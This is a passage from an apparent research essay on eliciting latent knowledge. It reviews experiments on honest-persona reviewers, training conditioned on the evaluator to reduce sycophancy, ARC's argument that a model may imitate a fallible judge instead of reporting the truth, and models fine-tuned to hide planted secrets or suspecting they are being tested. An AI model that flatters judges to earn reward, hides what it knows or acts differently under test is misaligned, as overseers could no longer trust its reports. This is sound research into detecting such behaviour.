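The headline accuracy of 96% is the average of the last row. By the same measure, the corrupted model scores 50%, not the "near 0%" that the abstract compares with it. The ordinary Llama had no information about the quirks and still caught almost half of the corrupted answers, which implies that many of them looked suspicious on the surface. The persona's advantage over the ordinary Llama is therefore a better measure of hidden knowledge. The persona's written reviews support the view that it used such knowledge, because they often named the fictional quirk that the answer had exploited.

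Half of the answers in the test were corrupted. If only 1% were corrupted, the same error rates would produce about 97 correct alarms and 465 false ones per 10,000 answers, so only 17% of alarms would be right. A developer could use the persona to choose which answers to investigate, but not to determine whether the model had misbehaved.

The best persona also works from slightly different activations than those that produced the answer, because turning on the adapter slightly changes how the model processes the whole conversation. When the researchers kept the adapter off until the review, so that the persona would use the original activations, accuracy fell to between 85% and 87%. The more accurate version may therefore depend partly on rereading the answer with altered weights, and less on access to what the model was computing when it wrote the answer.

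### Telling the model how good its judge is

Training for confessions and training for the honest persona both assume that a judge can recognize an honest report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* assumes instead that the judge is flawed, and tells the model so. Each training example includes a description of whoever is scoring it. When people use the model later, they describe an ideal evaluator instead and hope the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

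The method targets systematic errors. A model can often learn the truth despite random mistakes in its training data, because the truth fits the data more simply than the mistakes do. But if judges consistently prefer flattery, learning to flatter is a simple way to earn more reward. Labeling the judges who like flattery gives the model a way to separate flattery from the truth.

In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted articles, each labeled as strongly or moderately progressive or conservative. They then asked it for articles with the label "unbiased". Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.8% of the responses to be even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% for one trained with randomly assigned labels. The original Llama model scored 82.0%, so the labels reversed less than half of the drop caused by the slanted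 data, though the original model also refused to answer more often. These scores rest only on another language model's judgment, since there was no true answer to compare the responses with.

Their second experiment did have one, because it used one-digit addition. A user proposes a sum, and Qwen2.5 7B has to say whether it is right. Each example has a suggestibility score *s* for the evaluator. When the user's sum is wrong, the model earns

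$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{for saying so}\\ s & \text{for agreeing anyway.}\end{cases}$$

The evaluator's suggestibility *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training, and the test described an evaluator with *s* = 0. Models trained this way agreed with wrong sums 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it remained as sycophantic as before.

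The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered this kind of proposal four years earlier in *ELK prize results*. It describes a series of judges, H(1), H(2) and so on, each more careful or better informed than the last, whose judgments eventually become correct. A developer trains a model on the first *N* judges and hopes it generalizes to the truth. ARC's counterexample is that the model may instead imitate a later judge, H(*M*), which is better than any in the training data but still fallible. If imitating that judge is simpler and faster than translating honestly, nothing in the training favors the truth.

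Suppose that judge number *n* misses one theft in *n* + 1, so the first judge misses half and the ninth misses 10%. A developer who trains a model on the first nine judges may get one that imitates the ninety-ninth and misses only 1%. That would be a large improvement for an ordinary user, but the vault's planner would still tend to find plans that exploit the remaining 1%.

Some contestants proposed labeling each example with the number of its judge, as the new method does. The model then has to reproduce the errors of the early judges as well as the later ones, so it can't succeed by imitating H(*M*) on every example. ARC replied that the simplest way to reproduce these errors is probably to model where the training data came from, given the label. Such a model would behave badly when it got a label that the process could never have produced. For example, if every judge in the data had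 made some mistakes, the model might treat a label for a perfect judge as a clerical error or as a judge's exaggeration.

Descriptions in plain language might do better than numbers, because a language model already has some idea of what an unbiased or careful evaluator is like. But it learned that idea from human writing, so it may well understand "ideal evaluator" to mean the best human expert imaginable, who would also be fooled by a theft that no person could detect.

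Neither experiment tests ARC's counterexample. An unbiased article lies between the progressive and conservative ones, so the first experiment tests for output inside the range of the training data. In the second, any evaluator with *s* below 1 already gives more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. The model had practiced correcting users on evaluators with *s* at half that neutral value, and at zero it only had to keep doing so. A closer analogy to the vault would leave out every evaluator who rewards the correct answer, because no human judge would reward it when a theft is perfectly concealed.

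### Secrets that somebody already knew

All of these studies could measure success because the experimenters had planted the hidden fact or could check it themselves. This makes it possible to compare methods, but it also makes the tests easier than ELK.

People already have words for the planted facts, such as "the secret word is gold" and "this answer exploits a preference for population figures", and the models learned them from human text. None of the methods had to translate a concept that people lack, which is the difficulty in ARC's hard cases.

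Planting knowledge in a model can also leave traces that natural knowledge would not. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word-game and gender models only on data about the secret. Methods that read activations then did unrealistically well, because the training had biased the models' activations towards the secret in general. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that something similar helps the activation oracles. When they shifted a model's activations very slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected this before any change appeared in the text. Recognizing such a constant shift may be much easier than finding out what a model has concluded about a particular case.

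The tests also differ from ELK in why the model withholds the fact. Fine-tuning had taught the tested models to refuse or deny, usually with a few hundred examples, and some of that training was easy to get around, as the completions of the user's message show. ARC's human simulator was rewarded in training for answering as people would, not for keeping a secret, so there is no reason for a cleverly chosen opening or a promise of immunity to change how it answers.

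Researchers also used the known answers to tune their methods. Cywiński and colleagues chose the opening words that worked best, Karvonen and colleagues chose the better of two questions, and Dietz and colleagues reported the best of two to four instructions. These choices were mostly reasonable, and the first two groups made theirs on separate prompts, but those prompts still concerned secrets the researchers knew. A developer could tune a method on planted secrets and then apply it to real ones, but would have to assume that what works on planted secrets also works on real ones.

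Researchers can also get evidence without planting a fact for a test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to questions in English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated its activations into text, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. The faulty data independently confirmed what the descriptions had suggested.

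No record of a model's beliefs exists to confirm whether it believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed as they should. Signs that the model suspected a test appeared more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A developer could examine a reporter for the vault in the same way, for any theft that somebody knows how to stage, by varying how likely the theft was to succeed and checking whether the reporter's answers changed accordingly.
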